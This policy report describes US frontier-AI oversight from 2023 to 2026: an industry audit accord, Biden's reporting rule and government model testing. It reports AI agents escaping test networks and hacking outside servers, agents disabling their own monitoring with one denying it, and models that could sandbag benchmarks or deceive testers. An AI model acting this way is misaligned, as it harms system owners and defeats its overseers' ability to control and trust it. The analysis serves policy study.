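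Of the seven companies that made the first pledge in July 2023, including Microsoft and Amazon, only Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed the new accord. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) places Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, at the White House lunch where the executives agreed on the accord, although neither company signed it.

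The text came largely from one of the companies it covers. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) first reported that Zuckerberg began thinking about the pledge the week before, at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, after talking with the speaker of the House, Mike Johnson. He then discussed principles with Huang and circulated a draft before the lunch. Politico's sources gave a similar account and added that administration officials helped shape the text.

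### The four layers

Each company agreed to set up four layers of "controls and audits". *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) reproduces most of the accord's wording.

The first layer is internal controls. Companies must "monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models during training and deployment", where alignment means how closely a model's behavior matches what its developers intend. The controls should address cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that models do not hack into systems or enter them in unintended ways. Monitoring during training goes further than the 2023 red-teaming commitment, which covered major public releases, and it matters because a model can do damage in a laboratory test months before any customer uses it.

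The second layer is an internal team whose job is to make sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work and that problems get fixed. The third is an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same thing. The fourth is an independent committee of the company's board of directors, which oversees the work, receives reports from everyone else and ensures that problems get fixed.

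The arrangement resembles the way a public company checks its accounts, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside audit firm and an audit committee. In accounting, however, the law backs each step. Outside auditors work to common standards, a regulator inspects their work, and executives can go to prison for certifying false accounts. The accord has none of this legal backing, and nobody has yet settled what a competent audit of a frontier model should include.

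Suppose a developer is testing an unreleased model on hacking puzzles inside a network meant to be closed, and the model gets onto the internet and breaks into a stranger's server. Under the first layer, the developer's monitoring should detect this. The internal team should find out why the network was not closed and whether the alarm went off in time. The outside auditor would then judge whether the repaired controls work, and the board committee would receive the reports.

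That would be a serious response, but nobody in the chain has to stop the test, delay the model's release, or tell the server's owner. They do have to make sure the company fixes the problem, which might mean redesigning the test network or just adding another alert.

The accord provides three of the four kinds of oversight: operator control through the first two layers, external checking through the outside auditor, and some accountability through the board committee. It does not require a person to review what a model does case by case. It also addresses more than control, since the biological and chemical risks in the first layer come mainly from people misusing a model.

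### What the accord leaves out

Stan pointed out that the text contained no penalties or timeline. Companies also appear free to choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). An auditor who depends on a developer for the next contract may hesitate to write a damaging report, and customers cannot tell a harsh auditor from a lenient one if the report is secret.

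The independence of the board committee is also uncertain. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, for example, so he could replace directors on such a committee if they questioned a launch.

TechSpot also reported that Trump spoke of a board to oversee the safety of AI tools, without saying who would be on it. The accord provides only for a committee within each company.

| | July 2023 | September 2026 |
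|---|---|---|
| Companies | Seven, later sixteen | Six |
| Stage covered | Mainly public releases | Training and deployment |
| Role of outsiders | Help test models; report flaws | Assess whether the company's controls work |
| Role of the board | None specified | A committee oversees the controls and audits |
| Publication | Reports on significant new models | No requirement |
| Theft of weights | A separate commitment | No separate commitment |
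| AI-generated content | Watermarks or records of origin | No commitment |
| Power to halt a release | Nobody named | Nobody named |
| Penalty for breaking it | None | None |
| Relation to law | Lasts until regulation covers the same issues | Companies accept that it may make sense to codify the steps |

The 2026 accord has stronger provisions on internal supervision than the 2023 commitments, but weaker ones on public disclosure. A company that follows both would do more than a company that follows only one of them. The accord does not withdraw the 2023 commitments, but xAI never made them.

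About ten weeks later, the White House announced that the six companies would hire outside auditors by December 31, as Stan (2026) reported on December 6 in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The companies also set January dates for control standards and board reviews. The sequence is a little awkward, because auditors who start at the end of December may have only weeks to learn how a company works before its board review, and may begin before the company has finished the standards to audit against. Still, the dates let outsiders check whether the companies act on time.

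### Incidents before and after the signing

The companies had reason to mention hacking. Mascellino writes that Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organizations' systems without authorization. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed tests in which models went beyond the environments meant to contain them.

An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026. The government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". The accord would not have shortened the delay, since it has no rule on notifying people whose systems a model has entered.

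OpenAI has since been fairly open about such cases. It had published 19 by mid-October, Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Most dated from May or June, so the public learned of many months after they happened. No general federal rule required OpenAI to publish them, and other developers may have had similar incidents that they did not disclose.

On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, writes that the report came out halfway through a product presentation by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. If the report is right, OpenAI already had people doing some of the second layer's work, and they noticed a problem but lacked the power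 to make executives act. A board committee might supply that power if it receives warnings directly, but a summary prepared by the same executives would be much less useful.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models on September 20 and resumed on October 1, two days after Brockman signed the accord. TechSpot reported that a model had escaped containment and that the company's kill switch had failed. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI later described a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, and a review that a model must pass before it moves from research to staff use and then to release. Both measures go further than the accord, and OpenAI is free to drop them.

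On October 20 OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI thought the agents might just have been too persistent, in a harmless way, but it had no explanation it considered satisfactory. The first layer of the accord assumes that a company's monitoring keeps running while the model works. These cases suggest that an auditor should also test whether the model can interfere with that monitoring.

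The same day, METR, an independent group that evaluates frontier models, released a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, which is behavior contrary to what a model's developers intend. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mostly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

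METR also saw examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of the report, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outside readers could not have learned this from the public version. A simple pass or fail from an auditor would also have hidden this concern, because Anthropic would have passed. METR agreed that the risk was low, but the reason for that agreement will disappear as models become more capable.

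The METR review is a good model for the third layer, but the accord doesn't guarantee anything like it. Another signatory could choose a less demanding evaluator, limit what the evaluator sees and publish nothing.

### The case for voluntary pledges

Speed is the strongest argument for voluntary commitments. Zuckerberg's idea became a signed document in about a week, whereas Congress spent years trying to get OMB to issue its first guidance on agencies' use of AI. The House bill closest to the accord appeared on June 4, 2026. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), it would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year but also freeze state laws on AI development for three years, and House Democrats rejected it within hours. Congress does not appear to have passed it by early December.

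Companies also know things about their models that legislators don't, and they can use that knowledge to write pledges and revise them as models change. The 2023 pledge drew on it to list useful subjects for red-teaming, including models that copy themselves, a possibility few laws mentioned at the time. The 2026 signatories left most of the detail for later and agreed to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices. If the standards due in January are specific, they will strengthen the argument for voluntary commitments.

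Pledges can also lead to law. Three months after the first companies promised to test their models, Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their test results to the government. The 2026 accord contains the sentence "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." Amodei and Zuckerberg both called the accord "a start". But Basu writes that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as "mission accomplished" and credited Trump's leadership for companies accepting responsibility for safety.

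A pledge may also help a company's own staff in internal arguments. An engineer who wants to postpone a launch, for example, could point to a document the chief executive signed. But the report about OpenAI's ignored warnings shows that staff can lose such arguments, and nobody has measured how often the 2023 commitments helped them win.

### The case against them

A company can keep the easier promises and neglect the rest. The low scores for securing weights are consistent with this, though secrecy could also explain them. Either way, the pledge has a serious flaw, because outsiders can't tell whether a company is neglecting security or honestly keeping its measures secret.

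Breaking either pledge carries only an indirect legal risk, which comes from the Federal Trade Commission Act's ban on deceptive business practices. A developer could violate the Act by telling customers it had an independent auditor when it had none. Deception is harder to prove when the promise is to have "robust" controls, so breaking the vaguest commitments carries the least legal risk. A company can avoid even this risk by not signing, and Microsoft and Amazon have not signed.

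Critics worry more that pledges will replace law. On September 16, 2026, two weeks before the accord, a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute wrote to Senate leaders. The letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), called for binding, government-written standards and for audits that are "both mandatory and conducted independently". The signers acknowledged that voluntary transparency had improved but objected that it reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". The accord's third layer includes audits but does not make them mandatory.

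Some evidence supports the worry about displacement. Semafor reported that Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks persuaded the White House in May 2026 to postpone an executive order that would have created some oversight of powerful new models. The order would not have required licenses, and OpenAI supported it, so the industry was not united. In early September the administration was considering two designs for an AI regulator, both to be run by industry. Zuckerberg reportedly called Trump about the proposal (Constantin, 2026, *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*). By the end of the month he had drafted the accord.

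The accord did not necessarily prevent a stronger rule. Trump had resisted new AI regulation and told reporters that companies should police themselves. Without the accord, there might have been no federal commitment on internal controls. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the White House had already chosen voluntary cooperation for government testing of models that summer and kept the details of that framework private.

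Some senators still want a law. In mid-September Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). A law based on the accord could keep its four layers and add what the companies left out: a standard for auditors, a requirement to publish at least a summary of their findings, and a named person with the authority to stop a release. The companies have already agreed in principle to pay for auditors, so they would find it hard to argue that audits are unworkable. They might still object that published findings could help rivals or hackers, or oppose letting anyone but the chief executive stop a launch.

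## Compulsory reporting by frontier developers, 2023 to 2025

In October 2023 Biden turned part of the companies' pledges into a legal duty. Section 4.2 of his AI order, *Executive Order 14110* (2023), required the Commerce Department to make developers of the most powerful models report on their training plans, security and safety tests. No other president's order or memorandum since 2012 has placed a general duty of this kind on developers. The duty could also apply to companies that had not signed the pledges, such as xAI.

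### What developers had to report

The order gave Commerce 90 days to impose four reporting duties.

| Subject | What the report had to cover | What the order did not require |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Current and planned work on the models, and how the company protected it from attack | Permission to start |
| Model weights | Who owned and held them, and how the company protected them | A minimum level of security |
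| Safety tests | Red-team results and what the company did in response | A passing result |
| Large computing clusters | Their existence, location and total computing power | Any limit on size |

The first three duties applied to companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" such models, so the government could learn of a training run before it began. The fourth applied to anyone with a large enough cluster, whether or not they trained models on it.

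Until NIST wrote guidance on red-teaming, section 4.2 required companies to report the results of any safety tests they had conducted on certain dangers, but did not expressly require them to conduct any. Careful developers might therefore have had many worrying results to report while careless developers had none.

Section 4.2 also required Commerce to propose rules making US cloud companies report any foreign customer that used their computers to train a large model with potential for malicious hacking. The legal authority for these rules came from a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.

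### Models that could evade human control

The reporting duties applied to "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as models with at least tens of billions of parameters, trained on broad data, generally without human labels, and usable in a wide range of contexts. To qualify, a model also had to perform very well, or be easy to modify to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety.

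The order gives three examples of such risks. A model might make it much easier for non-experts to build or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws. The third example is a model "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

The civilian rules of the time addressed the risk that people would supervise AI badly because they trusted it too much. In the order's third example, supervision can fail because of what the model does. For instance, a model might behave well whenever it detects a test, so that testers approve it when they would otherwise have stopped it. The wording is loose enough to also cover a person who uses a model to hide from the authorities. But by listing loss of control next to nuclear weapons and cyberattacks,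 Biden made it a matter of national security policy and gave an agency a reason to ask companies about it.

A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards to stop users from accessing its dangerous abilities. This rule was sensible because model weights can be stolen.

The interim list of test results was narrower than the definition. It covered biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication, which bears directly on human control. It did not mention deception. Commerce could still have asked about deception, and its later proposal included a general question on safety and reliability.

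### The threshold of 10^26 operations

Because nobody can be sure how dangerous a model is before it exists, the order used compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in training, as an interim test. The reporting duties applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. These models are usually much smaller than chatbots, so nearly all of them would have fallen below the general threshold.

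The usual estimate of compute is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that a model reads. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the figures for Llama 3.1 405B, then one of the largest models with public weights. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

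6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

That is 38% of the threshold, so Meta did not have to report the model on the basis of its compute. With the same number of parameters, the model would have crossed the threshold at about 41 trillion training tokens. It is well above the European Union's AI Act threshold of 10^25.

The biological threshold was easier to cross. EvolutionaryScale, a startup, reported using about 1.07 × 10^24 operations to train its largest ESM3 protein model in 2024. That is about 1% of the general threshold but more than ten times the biological one.

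Computing clusters had a separate threshold, a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second. About 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips would reach that speed at the precision companies then commonly used for training. Such a cluster could perform 10^26 operations in under 12 days at full speed, or in about 29 days at a more realistic 40% of full speed.

### Whether compute measures risk

Compute has practical advantages as a test. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and an official can check it against the size of the cluster and the length of the run. It also spares small firms and most university laboratories, which cannot afford close to 10^26 operations. Among models built in similar ways, those trained with more compute are generally more capable.

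But the link between compute and capability changes as methods improve. The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. The model uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and the company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is less than a tenth of the compute for Llama 3.1 405B, yet DeepSeek reported better scores on most benchmarks. An American company that built the same model would have used about one-thirtieth of the compute at which reporting was required.

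A developer can also make a finished model more capable by giving it better tools or more time to reason, neither of which adds to its training compute. Two models trained with the same amount of compute can differ in whether they deceive their testers.

These are good objections to using compute as a measure of danger, but weaker ones to using it to decide which companies to question. If the threshold catches a harmless model, the developer fills in some forms. Missing a dangerous model is more serious, because the government may then hear nothing about it. That is a reason to set the threshold low and reduce it as training becomes more efficient. Commerce seemed to be considering raising it instead, noting that updating the technical conditions might limit how many more companies had to report.

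### The 2024 survey and the proposed rule

On January 26, 2024, two days before the order's deadline, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as likely developers. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said companies would have to report "every time they train a new large language model", according to *AI Tech Giants Will Have to Report Training and Safety Tests*. This overstated the duty, which covered only models above the thresholds.

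The public knows little about what the companies reported. A year after the order, the Department of Commerce said that companies had notified it of their red-team results and their plans to train powerful models, but it published no details. Much of what it received probably concerned plans, because in September 2024 Commerce believed that the threshold was still above "all or virtually all models in use". *AI disclosures*, a public-records request on the website MuckRock, asked for the reports of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and any others. Commerce had strong grounds to refuse, since the Defense Production Act generally bars the government from publishing confidential information it collects this way.

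To make reporting regular, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, proposed a rule in the Federal Register, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The bureau estimated that zero to 15 companies, all of them large, exceeded the thresholds. It expected the reports to take them about 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 330 hours each if there were 15.

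Each quarter, a company would have emailed the bureau about any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including those it planned for the next six months. The bureau would then have sent detailed questions, with 30 days to answer. Companies would have had 14 days to finish an incomplete answer and seven to clarify an unclear one. A company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop.

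The proposal kept the general threshold and left biological models to a separate survey. It counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, the same convention used in the estimate for Llama. If companies could count the pair as one operation, they could halve their totals without doing any less computation. The proposal also dropped the condition that a cluster's machines be in one data center, but raised the minimum speed of the connections between them.

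Quarterly notices would not always have given advance warning. If a developer had decided on May 1 to start a training run ten days later, its next notice would have been due on July 15. By then, a run just above the threshold could have been over for a month.

Incidents could have taken even longer to reach the government. For example, an OpenAI agent entered an Australian Medicare portal in June 2026. Under the proposed rule, OpenAI would have sent the bureau a notice by July 15 if it had a large enough run or cluster to report. The bureau could then have asked about safety problems and received an answer around mid-August. That would have been before the Australian government found out in September, but the rule would not have required anyone to tell Australia.

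Two groups that commented on the proposal wanted information from sources other than the companies themselves. The Future of Life Institute, in *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* (Chaudhry, 2024), asked for a confidential channel for workers, fuller reporting of safety practices and a registry of chips. The think tank IAPS, in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, proposed a voluntary reporting channel for staff and third parties. Such a channel would have helped with the gap in the order, because an employee could have reported a danger that the company had chosen not to test for.

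### Whether the Defense Production Act allowed it

Biden relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", rather than on the act's powers over contracts and supplies. Barack Obama had delegated the section 705 power to the Commerce Department in 2012. Anyone who willfully refuses to comply risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The fine is negligible for a large AI company, but the prison term might deter its executives.

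The legal objection is that Congress wrote the Act to secure supplies for national defense, and Biden used it to supervise the safety of commercial software. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research center, published a critical paper on section 4.2 that describes the Act as a "Cold War–era law". The Act's age doesn't limit how it can be used, though its purpose might. Section 705 covers information needed to enforce or administer the Act, so a report should help the government do something else the Act allows. It is hard to see how a chatbot's answers about viruses would help the government buy military equipment. An open-ended duty to report every quarter also looks more like regulation than an industry study.

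Commerce's reply was reasonable because section 705 expressly includes studies of whether American industry can support national defense, which the Act defines to include homeland security. The department already surveyed other industries under the same power. It argued that makers of military equipment, surveillance devices and security software were starting to depend on AI, so the government had to know which models would be available, whether they were reliable, and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them. It also argued that the government had to prepare the defense industry for adversaries who might use the models to develop weapons.

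The reply works better for some questions than for others. Questions about training plans and the security of model weights fit easily into a study of defense supply. Questions about loss of control also fit, because the military can't rely on a model that deceives its operators. Whether a chatbot could help a terrorist is less closely related to production, although the reference to homeland security gives Commerce some basis for asking.

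The department's announcement of the rule did not help its case. The Bureau of Industry and Security said the information would be vital for ensuring that the technologies "meet stringent standards for safety and reliability", which made the rule sound like safety regulation, although it contained no such standards. Section 705 would have been a poor basis for them anyway, because it is a power to ask questions and inspect records. If a company had reported that its model was learning to evade oversight, Commerce could have demanded more information, but would have needed another law to stop the training.

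No court appears to have decided the question.

### What became of the rule

Commerce had not finished the rule when Trump revoked EO 14110 on January 20, 2025. The revocation removed the instruction to collect the reports but left in place the Defense Production Act and Obama's delegation of authority under it, so the department could in principle have tried to continue.

Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) shows that the Commerce Department's spring 2025 agenda still listed the reporting rule at the "final rule stage". This is weak evidence that Commerce planned to finalize the rule, because the agenda contained dozens of rules and officials may have just carried this one over. Commerce does not appear to have issued a final version by early December 2026.

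The timing limited what the government could learn. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that xAI used several times 10^26 operations to train Grok 3, which the company released in February 2025. By that estimate, a model above the threshold reached the public within weeks of the revocation, when its developer no longer had to report on it under section 4.2.

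## Government testing of models before release

After Trump revoked EO 14110 in January 2025, developers no longer had to report on their most powerful models. The government kept testing some of these models under agreements with the companies, which the revocation did not cancel. A small office in the Commerce Department has run these tests under both Biden and Trump. In June 2026 Trump gave national security agencies their own testing process, and most of its rules are secret.

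### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute at a summit in Britain in November 2023 and placed it inside NIST. Its initial budget was $10 million, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*. The Department of Commerce wanted it to develop safety guidelines and work with companies, civil society and allied governments.

In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their release, but no power to stop a release. By the end of that year the institute and its British counterpart had published joint reports on one model from each company. The testers examined how well the models could carry out cyberattacks, help with biological research and write software, including software for AI development.

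The AI Safety Institute looked vulnerable to staff cuts when Trump returned to office, because most of its employees were still on probation. Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025) credits its survival to support in Congress and the industry and to its staff's technical skills. Musk's cost-cutters might have closed the institute, but his own company, xAI, had signed a testing agreement with it.

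Commerce renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. A month later, Trump's AI Action Plan made it responsible for evaluating frontier models for national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and for examining Chinese models. The plan also called for CAISI to help the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, with a program on interpretability, control and robustness. Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside a model, and control researchers look for ways to keep a model within the limits people set. According to the plan, this work is needed because developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular answer, which makes the model risky to use where lives are at stake.

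In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Action Plan, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The office has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though most reporting still uses the name CAISI.

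### What testers receive, and where the results go

The agreements of May 2026 cover tests before release, assessments afterwards and joint research, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). For models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, Anthropic promised in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) to give selected government partners early access to the model and its safeguards. It also promised technical staff to work alongside the testers, computing power for their tests, and prompt notice of serious "jailbreaks" (ways of getting around a model's safeguards).

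Testers with access to both a model and its safeguards can turn the safeguards off to find out whether the model can write a working attack on a power company's software. They can also test with the safeguards on to find out how hard an ordinary user would have to work to get that attack.

The developer usually gets the results first and can fix a problem before most people know about it. In 2025, for example, OpenAI wrote that CAISI had found two security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session. The company fixed them within one business day. This testing was useful even though CAISI could not have ordered the repair.

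CAISI also made some results public, including evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026. In June 2026, however, the administration told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out Trump's new order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to the White House asking it to let CAISI publish again where possible, arguing that the reports had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

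CAISI had still not resumed publishing them in November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. CAISI still publishes guidance, however. NIST's website lists a document on how developers should prepare for incidents while training and evaluating models, and a draft on measuring how much AI helps people perform tasks.

The office has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months, according to The Next Web's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*. The head of NIST now also does the job. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. That could give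 the staff more influence, but it could also tempt them to soften findings that embarrass the administration or a favored company.

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of the UK's AI Security Institute. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts this year's funding at about $15 million, including a loan. It also says that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute but none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found flaws and reported them privately.

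### Claude Mythos Preview and the cancelled signing

The new order grew out of concern about AI hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations, which used it to find and repair flaws in their own software. Epoch AI concluded in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. A law firm's analysis on Mondaq describes new frontier models as the catalyst for the order. Anthropic writes that it worked with the government on the order's approach for ten weeks up to the end of June, so the work began soon after the company restricted Mythos Preview.

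According to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), Trump was due to sign an earlier draft on May 21 but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI czar, raised concerns. The White House had already invited AI executives, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). Trump signed the final version on June 2 without a ceremony.

Accounts conflict on what changed between the draft and the final order. Lennett calls the two versions nearly identical, while BGR calls the final one scaled back. The clearest reported difference is a shorter review, cut from 90 days to 30. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes the 90-day testing as mandatory, but Gizmodo mentions only a longer window, and Semafor had reported that the draft would not have required licenses. The evidence that the review was shortened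 is therefore stronger than the evidence that Trump dropped a mandatory one.

### The order of June 2, step by step

Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified way to measure models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for working with developers. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead the work. Commerce, through NIST, is only one of the offices they consult, and the order does not mention CAISI.

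The agencies first build classified benchmarks, standard sets of tasks for comparing models. The order specifies that these measure "advanced cyber capabilities", but not what the tasks are. One task might be to break into a copy of a hospital's network. Secrecy has a technical benefit, because a developer who knew the exact tasks could train a model to pass them or to fail them on purpose.

The agencies also need a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", and that threshold is classified too. The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting other officials, and the agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". In 2023 Biden used a public threshold for training compute, so a company could work out for itself whether it had to report. Under the 2026 order, a company may have to ask whether its model is covered. The newer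 test measures what a model can do, which is closer to the risk than compute is, but outsiders can't check whether the NSA applies it consistently.

A participating developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The partners are meant to use the model to protect critical infrastructure. Elsewhere, the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that might need such tools.

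The 30 days therefore come before the partners get access, which may be some time before the public launch. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks on October 1 and to everyone on November 1. The government could start testing on about September 1, and the banks would then have a month to repair their software before criminals could use the model. If the developer had already set aside September for its own tests, the government's review would not delay the release.

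The last part of section 3 says that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. This limit applies only to that section, so the government keeps its powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners. On June 12, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export license before any foreign national could use either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone.

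The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic replied that several weaker models, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in showing that the danger was minor, but the government could check this claim by running those models.

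Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the researchers' technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. Some US organizations had already regained access to Mythos 5 on June 26.

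The order's legal basis was unusual because, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains, Commerce had advised companies since 2009 that using cloud software remotely is not an export if nobody transfers the technology or source code. A bill in Congress would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought Commerce lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued over the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government had not published the order.

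According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline but had little influence on the decision. Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

OpenAI's experience was gentler. On June 26 it released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies whose participation the government had approved, as Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports. OpenAI said it had limited the launch at the government's request. Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026) attributes the request to cybersecurity concerns. CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent experts to Washington to answer questions. The company then announced a public launch for July 9, 13 days after the limited one.

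A source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light". A White House official disputed this in *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release a model. OpenAI also described its case as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI may have been legally free to refuse, but the request came two weeks after Commerce had forced a competitor's best models off the market, so the company had good reason to agree.

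### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the August 1 deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On August 4 the White House went through the final version with invited companies. According to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, the framework was expected to mirror tests already under way, in which case it may have changed little for the largest developers.

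The order does not classify the framework or require the White House to publish it. One official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Most of what the public knows comes from people briefed on the meetings, whose accounts Axios reported in *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026).

| Subject | What sources told Axios | What remains unclear |
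|---|---|---|
| Covered models | Closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks | What counts as state of the art, or as a risk |
| Open models | Excluded | Whether another process covers dangerous ones |
| Security during review | Secure storage, limited access for employees, detailed logs | Who checks the logs |
| Reviewers | Officials from several offices | What happens if they disagree |
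| Version to submit | As close to the public release as possible | How much time that leaves for repairs |
| Trusted partners | Early access | Who they are, and whether foreign governments qualify |

Excluding open models is hard to justify on safety grounds. A company can switch off a closed model or add a filter, as Anthropic did, but it can't recall an open model once people have downloaded the weights. Testing before release would therefore be more useful for a powerful open model than for a closed one. A better argument for excluding open models is that they have usually been less capable than the best closed ones, and that small developers would struggle with secure storage and access logs.

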